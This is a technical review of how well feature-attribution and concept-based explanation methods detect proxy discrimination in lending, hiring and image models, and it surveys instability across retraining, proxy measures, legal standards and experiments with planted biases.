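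The theorem applies to any measure of importance, but most of the evidence comes from SHAP. On the tumour data, 41% of all feature pairs were unstable with TreeSHAP. The share was 91% for permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance falls when one column is shuffled, and 92% and 94% for approximations of two other importance measures. For small neural networks explained with KernelSHAP, it was 87%. Little of this came from KernelSHAP's random sampling, which alone made only 11% of pairs unstable. Caraker and colleagues also tested attention weights in a language model, where 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable after retraining. They did not test LIME, integrated gradients or concept activation vectors.

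Other work suggests that the problem extends to neural networks but depends on the source of the randomness and on whether one examines pixels or larger regions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) applied several families of explanation methods, including gradient-based ones, and found that some networks with nearly identical performance relied on different input features. But explanations stayed relatively consistent when the randomness came from shuffling the data or from dropout, which switches off random units during training. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution maps for images can vary between training runs, but its own measures, correlations based on the contributions of whole image regions, remained stable across seeds. An auditor may therefore be able to trust a finding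 about the region around the mouth even if the individual pixels highlighted there change between runs.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds, typically 25, and averaging the importance of each feature. If the average gap between two features is too small to distinguish from zero, the auditor reports a tie. In simulated data with correlations of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals from 19% to 4%.

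To keep the error rate for a pair at 5%, the number of models must be at least

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

so halving the gap quadruples the number of models. For the perimeter and area of the tumour nuclei, the formula gives about 120. Averaging over 25 models reduced the reversals for this pair only from 45% to 30%. Caraker and colleagues report that they disappeared with 50, but this is probably an artefact, because they had trained only 50 models and every average over all of them is the same. If two features are exactly equal in importance, no number of models can put them in a reliable order, and a tie is the correct result.

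Averaging requires the training data and the lender's exact procedure, which outside auditors rarely have. It also multiplies the computation needed for training, which is manageable for small tree models but not for a large language model.

### The model that is actually deployed

One objection is that the lender judges applicants with one model, not with all the models it might have trained. If the deployed model computes 0.9a + 0.1b, then a is its most important feature, and an explanation that ranks a first is faithful. The average over retrained models would give a and b equal importance, which is wrong for this model. Caraker and colleagues accept this point, noting that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking and that the instability appears only when someone retrains it or compares it with others.

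The objection is decisive for a rejected applicant who wants to know what the deployed model did. The auditor should explain that model, check the result with direct queries, and ignore models that nobody used. But a regulator may want to know whether a lender's way of building models tends to favour a proxy. The deployed model is then only one sample of what that process produces, and a finding about it may no longer hold after the next monthly update.

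Retraining also gives a lender a way to pass a ranking-based audit. If each seed has a 50% chance of ranking the proxy below the legitimate feature, five attempts will produce at least one model that passes about 97% of the time. The explanation of that model would be correct. Yet if the two features are nearly identical, as a and b are, the lender's decisions and any difference in approval rates between groups would hardly change.

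### What a proof of possible failure says about typical models

The worst-case theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that misleading models exist, but not how often training produces them. Training favours some functions over others, so a lender's network is not an arbitrary function, and it may be almost linear over the range that interests an auditor.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tried to calculate how often attributions fail on average, using one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They compared the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with whether the score was rising or falling there, and conclude that the two disagree at least a quarter of the time. However, their proof relies on the average baseline value being zero, which the stated conditions do not require. For n = 2, averaging over the baselines −0.8 and +0.8 gives the wrong sign for about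 31% of models, while using only the baseline +0.8 gives the wrong sign for about 2%. Even for such simple models, the failure rate depends so much on the baseline that no single figure applies to attributions in general.

Without further knowledge of the model, the theorem means that an auditor cannot treat a zero attribution from integrated gradients as proof that the score would stay the same if the feature changed, even if the attribution was computed exactly. The experiments on trained networks show that this is a practical concern for small changes to single features. They did not test whether attributions can detect a strong dependence on a protected attribute, which is an easier task because the signal is larger. Testing this requires models whose bias is known in advance.

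## Whether an influential feature stands in for a protected attribute

Whether the invented lender's penalty on the marked district amounts to a penalty on race depends on who lives there.

Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B, and all have an income of 0.8. Those inside the district score 0.4 and those outside it score 0.8, and the lender approves scores above 0.5.

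| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the marked district | 80% | 20% |
| Mean score | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Approved | 20% | 80% |

Group membership is not an input to the formula, so neither LIME nor integrated gradients can give it an attribution. Both methods would give the district the same attributions if half of each group lived there, even though the lender would then approve 50% of both groups. Averaging integrated gradients over all applicants as baselines doesn't change this, because half of all applicants live in the district either way.

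The auditor therefore needs data on applicants' group membership, which the model does not contain. Group A makes up 80% of the district's applicants but only 50% of all applicants, so an applicant's district helps predict their group. Group A's share of the district's applicants also depends on the group's overall size. If only 10% of all applicants belonged to group A, and each group's members were as likely to live in the district as before, group A would make up about 31% of the district's applicants.

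The auditor also has to check whether using the district causes the gap in approvals. Without the penalty, everyone would score 0.8 and be approved, so here the penalty causes the entire gap.

### Proxy capacity and proxy use

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, build on Tschantz's work to distinguish two properties. Proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from a feature. Proxy use is the extent to which the feature drives the model's predictions. For example, photographs of faces can reveal skin colour, but a face recognition model does not necessarily use that information. Attributions provide evidence about how much a model uses a feature, but not about how much the feature could reveal about the protected attribute.

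Datta and colleagues require both properties and measure each with a formula. The association between a quantity X inside the model and a protected attribute Z is

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The result is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The influence of X is the probability that a decision changes when X takes the value it has for another, randomly chosen applicant. A model has proxy use if some quantity inside it exceeds a chosen minimum on both measures.

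The marked district has an influence of 0.5 and an association of only 0.16, which looks small for a feature that causes a 60-point gap in approvals. Its squared correlation with group membership, another common measure of association, is 0.36, so a threshold chosen for one measure can't be used for another.

The formula measures association in both directions because enough inputs could together predict almost any protected attribute, so a one-way measure would flag nearly every model. If only the last digit of a ZIP code indicates race, the formula flags the use of that digit but not of the whole code. Datta and colleagues therefore split a model into its intermediate steps, such as the individual branches of a decision tree, and test each one.

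They tried this on Adult, a census dataset, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as an approved loan. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, whose first split used relationship status. Its values include "husband" and "wife". LIME could have shown that relationship status mattered, but an auditor would have had to look at the values to see that it revealed gender.

The search works for decision trees, linear models and other models that can be written as short formulas. Datta and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work.

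### Groups concentrated in a few values

An average measure of association can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes to look instead for the value or range of a feature where a group is most concentrated. The test flags the feature if the group's share there reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants. B is the required strength of evidence, meaning how many times more common the value must be among group members than among others. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of all applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require B to be about 614 for the smaller group, so it would rarely detect proxies for minorities.

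In simulated data, Sharma created a feature with a narrow range in which 86% of people belonged to the group, above the threshold of 83%, even though the feature's overall correlation with group membership was 0.02. Weerts and colleagues found a similar case in the Adult dataset, where relationship status scored only 0.27 out of 1 on an average measure of association with sex, although the value "husband" applied to 19,715 men and one woman.

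Living in the marked district is four times as common in group A as in group B. Sharma's test would flag this feature if the threshold, also called B, were 3 but not if it were 19, even though the district causes the entire approval gap. Sharma lets the lender choose the threshold and suggests basing it on features that practitioners already accept, such as credit scores. This could make current industry practice the standard for judging new features. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

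Lenders often don't know applicants' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses, which makes groups look less concentrated than they are. Suppose the estimated probability of belonging to a group is 0.9 for every member and 0.1 for everyone else. An area where 95% of people belong to the group then appears to be 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but warns that this correction fails if the tested feature was itself used in the estimate. The correction would be unsuitable for the marked district if the lender had estimated race from addresses.

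### Features that reveal a group only in combination

Sharma's test examines one feature at a time. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being above a certain age identifies someone as a man, but the two together do. If a hiring model adds one point for applicants who meet both conditions, integrated gradients gives each feature +0.5 when the baseline is an applicant who meets neither. These two numbers don't show that the bonus goes only to men.

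Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search for such combinations automatically. A linear model adds up terms β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, and they consider every component of the form

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

so a component can include all, part or none of each term. They measure association by the squared correlation between P and the protected attribute, and influence by the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's output.

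One study looked for proxies in a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, none of which measured race directly. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The best single variable had an association of 0.73 with this attribute, while a combination of 58 variables reached 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34. A list of 90 attributions would not reveal this combination, and retraining the model could change the order of correlated variables in the list.

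Another component in the same model had an influence of 14.5, because other terms cancelled most of its variation before it reached the output. One difficulty with defining proxy use by a model's internal steps is that a step can meet the definition even if later steps undo its effect. Datta and colleagues accept this because they proved that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties they consider natural. Under their definition, two models can differ in proxy use even if they agree on every applicant's score.

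For other kinds of model, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the suspected features. It should be the same type as the deployed model so that it can find the same kinds of pattern. An auditor could start with the features that LIME or integrated gradients ranks highest. If the second model succeeds, those features have proxy capacity, but the deployed model may use them in some other way.

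### Proxy discrimination in a single decision

In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) start from an abductive explanation, a set of an applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, with every feature in the set needed for that guarantee. They check which real people have all the features in the set. If the set does not include gender but only men have this combination, they count the explanation as a factor of proxy discrimination.

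Their example is Yahya, a man rated a good risk by a model trained on a simplified German credit dataset. The explanation consists of his age, his savings, the duration of his last credit, his wish to buy a car, and his being single. The dataset contains no single women who wanted to buy a car, so the explanation applies only to men. Switching Yahya's gender and querying the model again would be an unreliable check, because it would create an applicant unlike anyone in the data.

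Sonna and Grastien nevertheless conclude that the decision was fair. They argue that people with the same aptitude can have different features depending on their group, so they look for an equivalent explanation for women. Women who match Yahya on age, savings and credit duration but are not single also get a good rating.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that single men buying cars and women who are not single are equivalent, which the method does not test. The example is also a proof of concept with ten yes-or-no features. The definition covers only explanations that apply exclusively to one group. It would not flag the marked district in the loan example, because although the district guarantees refusal, some of the refused applicants belong to group B.

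### Whether the feature causes the gap

An auditor who can query the model can hold a suspected feature constant and recalculate the approval rates, as in the loan example. This test may understate the feature's role if other features depend on it. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. If studying computer science leads to more experience, degree subject affects applicants' chances even though its attribution is close to zero.

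In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) use a proxy test that needs only a set of prices. They fit two regressions that predict the price from the suspected feature and other accepted factors, one with group membership and one without. If adding group membership changes the suspected feature's coefficient by more than 10% and the change is statistically significant, they flag the feature as a proxy.

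The test flagged 16 of 34 companies when applied to their car insurance quotes in Illinois, with an official measure of local insurance losses as the suspected proxy. At every company, premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in areas where most residents belonged to minorities than in white areas with comparable risk.

However, the test would not identify the marked district as a stand-in for group membership. Regressing the loan scores on the district gives a coefficient of −0.4, and adding group membership leaves it unchanged because the district already explains every score. The coefficient can shift only if a gap between the groups remains after the auditor controls for the suspected feature, which means the regression does not explain part of the pricing. The Illinois results are therefore better evidence of an unexplained price gap than of the loss measure standing in for race. Huang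 and Hooker present the data as an illustration and note that approved factors they could not observe might explain some of the gap.

### When using a correlated feature is justified

Suppose the lender drops the district penalty and scores applicants on income alone. In group A, 80% have an income of 0.4 and 20% have 0.8, while in group B the shares are reversed. The mean scores are again 0.48 and 0.72, and the lender again approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Income now has the same association with group membership and the same influence on decisions as the district had. Many people would still judge the two policies differently, because income affects whether someone can repay.

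Some argue that relevant features are legitimate even if they reveal group membership. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who point out that removing such features makes decisions less accurate. The loss of accuracy varies. When Sharma removed education from a model that predicted income, the model's score for ranking people correctly fell from 0.896 to 0.887, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

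*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that policymakers may expect developers to find and eliminate strong proxies. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that past discrimination may have affected the outcome a model predicts. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a feature that predicts arrests accurately may only reproduce that practice.

As a compromise, Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one variable whose use is justified. A component that includes this variable is then acceptable only if it would not be a proxy with the variable removed and is not much more strongly associated with the protected attribute than the variable alone. They tested this on an approximation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. With gang membership exempt, no remaining component had an association with race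 above 0.033. The method does not determine which variable deserves the exemption.

Others consider why a feature is predictive. According to Weerts and colleagues, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz hold that proxy discrimination occurs when a feature predicts the outcome because the protected attribute is causally linked to that outcome. Suppose 80% of group A and 90% of group B would repay a loan, wherever they live. Repayment would then be 82% in the marked district and 88% elsewhere, so the district would look useful for predicting repayment even though location makes no difference within either group. An auditor could detect this by comparing repayment inside and outside the district within each group. But this lender has approved nobody in the district, so it has no repayment data from there.

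Laws differ on when lenders may use neutral criteria that disadvantage a protected group. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that, under the US credit rules in force until July 2026, a lender could defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet. The new rule covers neutral criteria only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals", as quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, and attributions can't show that intention. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the change does not affect disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so unequal outcomes can still matter for home loans.

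European Union law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination, which includes using a feature "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues explain that British courts apply this rule only if everyone the feature disadvantages belongs to the protected group. In one case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. This disadvantaged only men, so it was direct discrimination. The marked district would not meet the British test, because it also disadvantages some members of group B. Using it could still be indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify.

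Accuracy is not a defence to direct discrimination. The EU's highest court ruled that insurers may not use gender to set premiums, even though gender helps to predict claims.

### Where concept activation vectors help

Tests of association require an interpretable feature, such as district or income. When no single input represents a trait, as with skin colour in a photograph, a concept activation vector can serve as that feature.

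The method can also test group membership in the loan example if the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that computes the same scores. The auditor uses applicants from group A as examples and applicants from group B as counterexamples. Since all incomes are equal, the network produces only two activation patterns, one for people inside the district and one for people outside it. If the auditor computes the CAV for group A as a difference of means, it points from the outside pattern to the inside one. If the loan score falls steadily in that direction, the TCAV score for approval is 0, which correctly indicates that the network penalises a trait associated with group A.

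But the TCAV score would be the same if 51% of group A and 49% of group B lived in the district. The groups' average activations would differ much less, but scaling the CAV to length 1 removes that information. The accuracy of the classifier behind the CAV does reflect the difference: it is 80% in the original example and 51% in this one. An auditor therefore needs the accuracy to judge how well the district stands in for group membership, and the TCAV score to judge whether the model uses the district. The 90% accuracy that Nicolson and colleagues generally required would exclude both CAVs, including the one that reveals a 60-point gap in approvals.

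The CAV also cannot distinguish a justified feature from an unjustified one. If group A also had lower incomes, its CAV would combine income and district, and a TCAV score of 0 would not show which of them the network was penalising.

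## Experiments in which the bias was planted

Most deployed models have no ground truth about their biases, so researchers test explanation methods on models in which they have planted a bias. They train a model on data with an added signal that predicts the label, confirm that the model relies on the signal, and check whether the explanation shows this. They can also test for false positives by applying the method to a second model that does not rely on the signal.

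Most of these experiments predate 2025 and used old image networks, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, so the exact scores may not carry over to newer models.

### Making sure that the model uses the signal

A model trained on data with a planted signal does not necessarily use that signal. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier experiment in which the background of each photograph perfectly predicted whether it showed a dog or a bird. A network trained on those photographs could also classify them accurately from the animal alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might have been right. The experiment counted such an explanation as wrong because the earlier researchers had assumed that a correct one would highlight only the background.

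Zhou and colleagues solve this by weakening all the other clues. Before planting the signal, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that ignores the signal then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. If r is 0.8, a model that is right 95% of the time on a large test set must be using the signal. If r is 0.5, the labels are random and only the signal predicts them. The drawback is that a model trained this way relies on almost nothing but the signal, whereas a real hiring model would mix gender with qualifications.

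For text, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, 2021) use two checks on a test set in which a planted word pattern determines every label. A model trained with the pattern should label almost every example correctly, and a model trained on the original data should do no better than chance. Their models passed both checks, with accuracy of at least 99.7% in the first and 50% in the second.

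Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly measure how much a network relies on a planted signal. They link the signal to one class, add it to images that the network assigns to other classes, and count how many switch to the linked class. They treat a network as reliant if more than 85% switch, and as clean if fewer than 10% do for every signal they test. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query to auditors, and it is easy here because the researchers know which signal to add.

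### Captions that were more or less reliable

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. They trained four networks, each with a different noise level p, which is the probability that a random word replaces the correct caption. At p = 0 every photograph of a cab has the caption "cab", and at p = 1 the captions are useless for identifying what is in the photograph.

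A network could learn to use the photograph, the caption or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had learned to recognise the object, and if it dropped, the network had depended on the caption. They then computed one CAV from photographs of each class and another from captions in images whose other pixels had all been shuffled.

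The TCAV scores closely followed the accuracy results. For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept were both high at every noise level, so the networks relied on the image even when the captions were perfectly reliable. For cucumbers, both measures rose as the captions became less reliable.

This is good evidence that TCAV can tell which of two visible cues matters more, although it comes from only four networks. The ground truth is also approximate, because accuracy without captions shows whether the network can manage with the photograph alone, but not which cue it follows when both are present. A network might recognise an uncaptioned cab and still classify it as a cucumber when it is captioned "cucumber". Photographs with deliberately wrong captions would have tested this. The researchers also knew both candidate cues and built a CAV for each, whereas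 an auditor may not know which cues to test.

### The cause of a bias and its degree

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, planted a gender bias of varying strength. They collected photographs of doctors and nurses, with equal numbers for each combination of profession, gender and skin colour. They then fine-tuned five AlexNet networks on different mixtures of these photographs, ranging from only male doctors and female nurses to only female doctors and male nurses.

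The first of these networks correctly classified 81.0% of male doctors but 62.8% of female doctors, and 77.5% of female nurses but 57.0% of male nurses. The gaps are 18.2 and 20.5 points, and the paper's measure of unfairness is their average, 19.4.

For TCAV, Tong and Kagal used 100 photographs for each of the concepts "man" and "woman". In the same network, "man" scored 100% and "woman" 54% for doctors, and "man" scored 98% and "woman" 56% for nurses. Their TCAV-based measure is the average of the differences for the two professions, 46 and 42 points, which comes to 44 points.

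| Men to women among training doctors (reversed for nurses) | Accuracy gap, in points | TCAV-based measure, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 19.4 | 44.0 |
| 3:1 | 3.7 | 37.5 |
| 1:1 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 1:3 | 9.2 | 32.5 |
| 0:1 | 25.9 | 34.5 |

TCAV identified the cause of the bias, since the measure was far lower for the balanced network than for the other four. But the measure was not a reliable guide to the size of the bias. The network trained at 3:1 had a gap of only 3.7 points but a higher TCAV measure than the network with the largest gap, 25.9 points. An auditor who used TCAV to decide which model to fix first would put the 3:1 network ahead of the one with the largest gap.

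The published average gap of 2.0 points for the balanced network looks like an error, because the network's subgroup accuracies give gaps of 2.8 and 5.2 points, which average 4.0. If the average is 4.0, the 3:1 network was no less fair than the balanced one, although its TCAV measure was almost six times as high. But the experiment used only one network for each ratio, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

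Part of the mismatch arises because TCAV scores ignore the size of an effect. Tong and Kagal add that a positive sensitivity to a concept does not mean the image received its prediction because of that concept. But the accuracy gap is also an imperfect measure of how much a network relies on gender. A network can raise every man's doctor score slightly without changing many decisions, so that gender influences the scores but accuracy is almost equal across the groups.

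The individual scores are harder to explain. The network trained only on female nurses recognised far fewer male nurses than female ones, yet moving towards "man" raised its nurse score for 98% of the nurse photographs. This may be because TCAV examines each class's score separately. If a shift towards "man" raises both scores but raises the doctor score more, it still pushes the prediction towards "doctor". An auditor of a model with two outcomes should therefore test the difference between the two scores.

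The CAVs may also have captured more than gender. Tong and Kagal used the opposite gender as counterexamples for each CAV, so the "man" and "woman" CAVs should point in opposite directions. If a shift along one CAV raises the network's score for a profession, a shift along the other should lower it. The two TCAV scores for a profession should therefore add up to no more than 100%, but for doctors in the balanced network they add up to 171%.

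The choice of concept photographs also caused problems. The first set, taken from a standard collection of faces, worked poorly because it contained head portraits, while the test images showed whole bodies. The replacement set showed mostly white people. In a parallel experiment with basketball and volleyball players, this raised the gender concepts' scores for volleyball because the CAVs measured race and gender together, as in the earlier example of a "woman" set made up mostly of white women.

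Tong and Kagal also examined Grad-CAM, a method that highlights influential regions of an image. For the network trained on male doctors and female nurses, 38 of 200 explanations focused on gendered features such as the face or hair, compared with 32 for the balanced network. Most of the 38 would therefore have appeared without the biased training data, though an auditor who saw only those might take them as proof of bias.

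### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues separate three situations that an auditor might face. They used X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates the stage of bone development, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. They then compared the explanations of reliant and clean networks in three ways:

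- **Known signal.** They explain the reliant network's predictions for images that contain the signal, and compare the result with a map that marks only the signal. A high similarity is good.
- **Unknown signal.** They explain both networks' predictions for images without the signal, and compare the two maps. A high similarity is bad, because nothing would alert an auditor who had no image containing the signal.
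- **False alarm.** They explain the clean network's predictions for images that contain the signal. They compare the result with the reliant network's map, and also with the map that marks only the signal. A high similarity is bad in both cases.

For feature attributions they measure similarity with SSIM, an index of how alike two images look, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Integrated gradients had these scores when the signal was the hospital tag:

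| Measure | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| False alarm, against the map of the signal | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| False alarm, against the reliant network | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

On the dog photographs, the explanation matched the tag with a score of 0.79 when the network relied on the tag (first row) and 0.77 when it did not (second row). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. The difference was 0.06 for knees and 0.21 for hands. Some of the attribution to the tag in clean networks could be faithful, since a network counts as clean even if the tag slightly changes a score, as long as it rarely changes the class. But an auditor could not tell from the map whether the tag's effect was slight or decisive.

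Integrated gradients largely missed the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it, with scores for the known signal of 0.19, 0.17 and 0.31. A bias can also take this form. If clinics that mostly treat one ethnic group had older scanners, their images might be slightly blurrier, and a network could use the blur as a proxy for ethnicity without any single patch of the image looking suspicious.

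TCAV was better at avoiding false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues used the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV scores distinguished networks that relied on that signal from clean ones, and the researchers found no sign that TCAV wrongly flagged the clean networks. It failed to detect reliance on blur, even when they used blur as the concept.

To test whether TCAV could detect a signal unknown to the auditor, the researchers used only anatomical concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the forearm bones. The scores of networks that relied on the planted signal did not differ significantly from those of clean networks. This does not prove that there is no difference, but the result is plausible because TCAV tests only concepts the auditor thinks of. An auditor who tests "woman" and "elderly" may get no hint that the model relies on headscarves.

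Software that proposes concepts automatically could help with this. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step, which isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Do explanations reveal a signal that nobody suspects?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested reliably reveals an unknown signal. Their scores in the tag experiments support this for guided backpropagation, another attribution method, but not for integrated gradients. With guided backpropagation, the maps for networks that relied on the tag and for clean networks had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75. With integrated gradients, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale, so the two networks' maps looked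 different even on images without the tag. By the measure's definition, that difference might have alerted an auditor.

The low scores don't show that integrated gradients can find unknown signals, either. Two clean networks trained with different random seeds can also have different attribution maps, so one would need to know how similar such maps are before interpreting a score of 0.35. An auditor also has only the deployed network, with no clean version to compare it with. Even a visible difference would not show that a hospital tag had caused it.

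Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied with a different test in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They trained a classifier to predict from a single explanation whether it came from a reliant or a clean network. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on networks that were not used in its training. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than chance.

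For each signal, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier learned from 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30. The signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. Integrated gradients had these scores, where "unaffected images" contain no signal and belong to classes that the signal did not mark:

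| Signal | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unaffected images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The most surprising result is that, on the 3D shapes, explanations of images unaffected by the signal were almost always enough for the classifier to detect that a network relied on it. People would see no obvious clue in the same explanations. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain substantial information about unknown signals and that researchers need better ways to extract it.

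This is consistent with the view that an auditor would miss such signals, because the classifier learned from 140 networks in which the researchers had planted and labelled a reliance on that signal. Although the signal was absent from some of the images, an auditor would have to suspect it before training such networks. The classifier might also recognise a side effect of training on altered images rather than the reliance itself, and simple shapes are much more uniform than photographs of people.

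The reply does undermine SSIM as a measure. On the 3D shapes, the maps of reliant and clean networks had a similarity of 0.81 to 0.85 for images without the signal, which counts as high, yet the classifier separated them almost perfectly. When Cardozo and colleagues replaced the explanations with pure noise in another test, the known-signal score was still 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, report a similarity near zero for two random images, perhaps because the two teams scaled their maps differently before comparing them. An SSIM score alone, whether high or low, does not show whether an explanation would help an auditor.

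Cardozo and colleagues also tested a concept-based method, CME, which scored between 0.57 and 0.74 across all images. It works differently from TCAV, so their experiment provides no evidence about TCAV.

### Why striking features cause false alarms

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, looked for the cause of false alarms in attribution maps. They trained 25 networks to tell cats from dogs on each of three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the class. In the second, half of each class had it, so it was uninformative. In the third, no photograph had it.

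The first group of networks relied on the watermark. Their score for ranking images correctly, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. The second group scored 0.89 in both cases. A useful explanation should therefore highlight the watermark much more strongly for the first group.

Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average importance of all pixels in the image. In all three groups, this ratio was about 2 for images with the watermark and about 1 for images without it. For integrated gradients in the first two groups, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 70% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2%. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

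They then repeated the experiment with the colour coding reversed, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The networks were about as accurate as before, but integrated gradients now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark in the first two groups. A common choice of baseline, all zeros, would help to explain this, since pixels with values near zero then get little attribution.

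Some of the importance given to an uninformative watermark could still be faithful. When half of the test images had a watermark, the networks trained without watermarks became slightly worse at ranking images, falling from 0.90 to 0.87, so the watermark did affect their output. A network in the second group may also use the watermark to work out what the picture looks like underneath. Clark and colleagues test whether attributions identify features that carry information about the label, which is a stricter requirement than influence on the output but the relevant one for an auditor looking for a learned bias.

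A brightly coloured headscarf would stand out from its surroundings as a watermark does, so integrated gradients might highlight it even in a network whose training data contained no link between headscarves and the outcome. Clark and colleagues used default settings and one standard type of image network, so a better baseline might reduce the effect.

### Planted signals and LIME

Adebayo and colleagues, Tong and Kagal, Cardozo and colleagues, and Clark and colleagues did not test LIME, so the evidence on it comes from other experiments. Adebayo and colleagues do cite LIME's success in exposing the husky classifier's reliance on snow.

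Zhou and colleagues tested attribution methods on photographs of similar-looking bird species. They randomised the labels and then altered the images of one class by blurring them, changing the brightness, shifting the colours, or adding noise or a watermark. Because the labels were random, a network could be more than 95% accurate only by using the alteration, and 70 of the 100 networks reached that accuracy. Almost all of the attribution for these networks should therefore fall inside the altered area.

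None of the five methods tested, including LIME, achieved this consistently. SHAP came closest. When the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution there, compared with 40% for a random map. For most methods and alterations, the share hardly rose as a network became more accurate during training, although the network must have come to rely more on the alteration.

Methods that hide parts of the image, as LIME does, also have difficulty when a network relies on the absence of something. LIME can cover a watermark to see what changes, but it can't add one to an image that has none. Similarly, if a hiring model rewards membership of a men's rowing club, LIME can reveal this on the CVs of members. But it can't list the missing club as a reason for rejecting a woman's CV, because it only deletes words that are there.

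Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before examining the real model, developers train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. An employer could do this with its own recruitment data, using gender as the known feature. A method that passes could still miss subtler biases, but failure would be a good reason not to trust it on the real model.

Bastings and colleagues tested LIME and integrated gradients on text. They planted made-up words in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest case a single word determined the label, much as the name of a religious group might lead a model to call a comment toxic. In another the word affected the label only if a second word was present, and in a third the order of two words determined the label. They used the methods to explain the predictions of BERT and of an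 LSTM, an older type of network.

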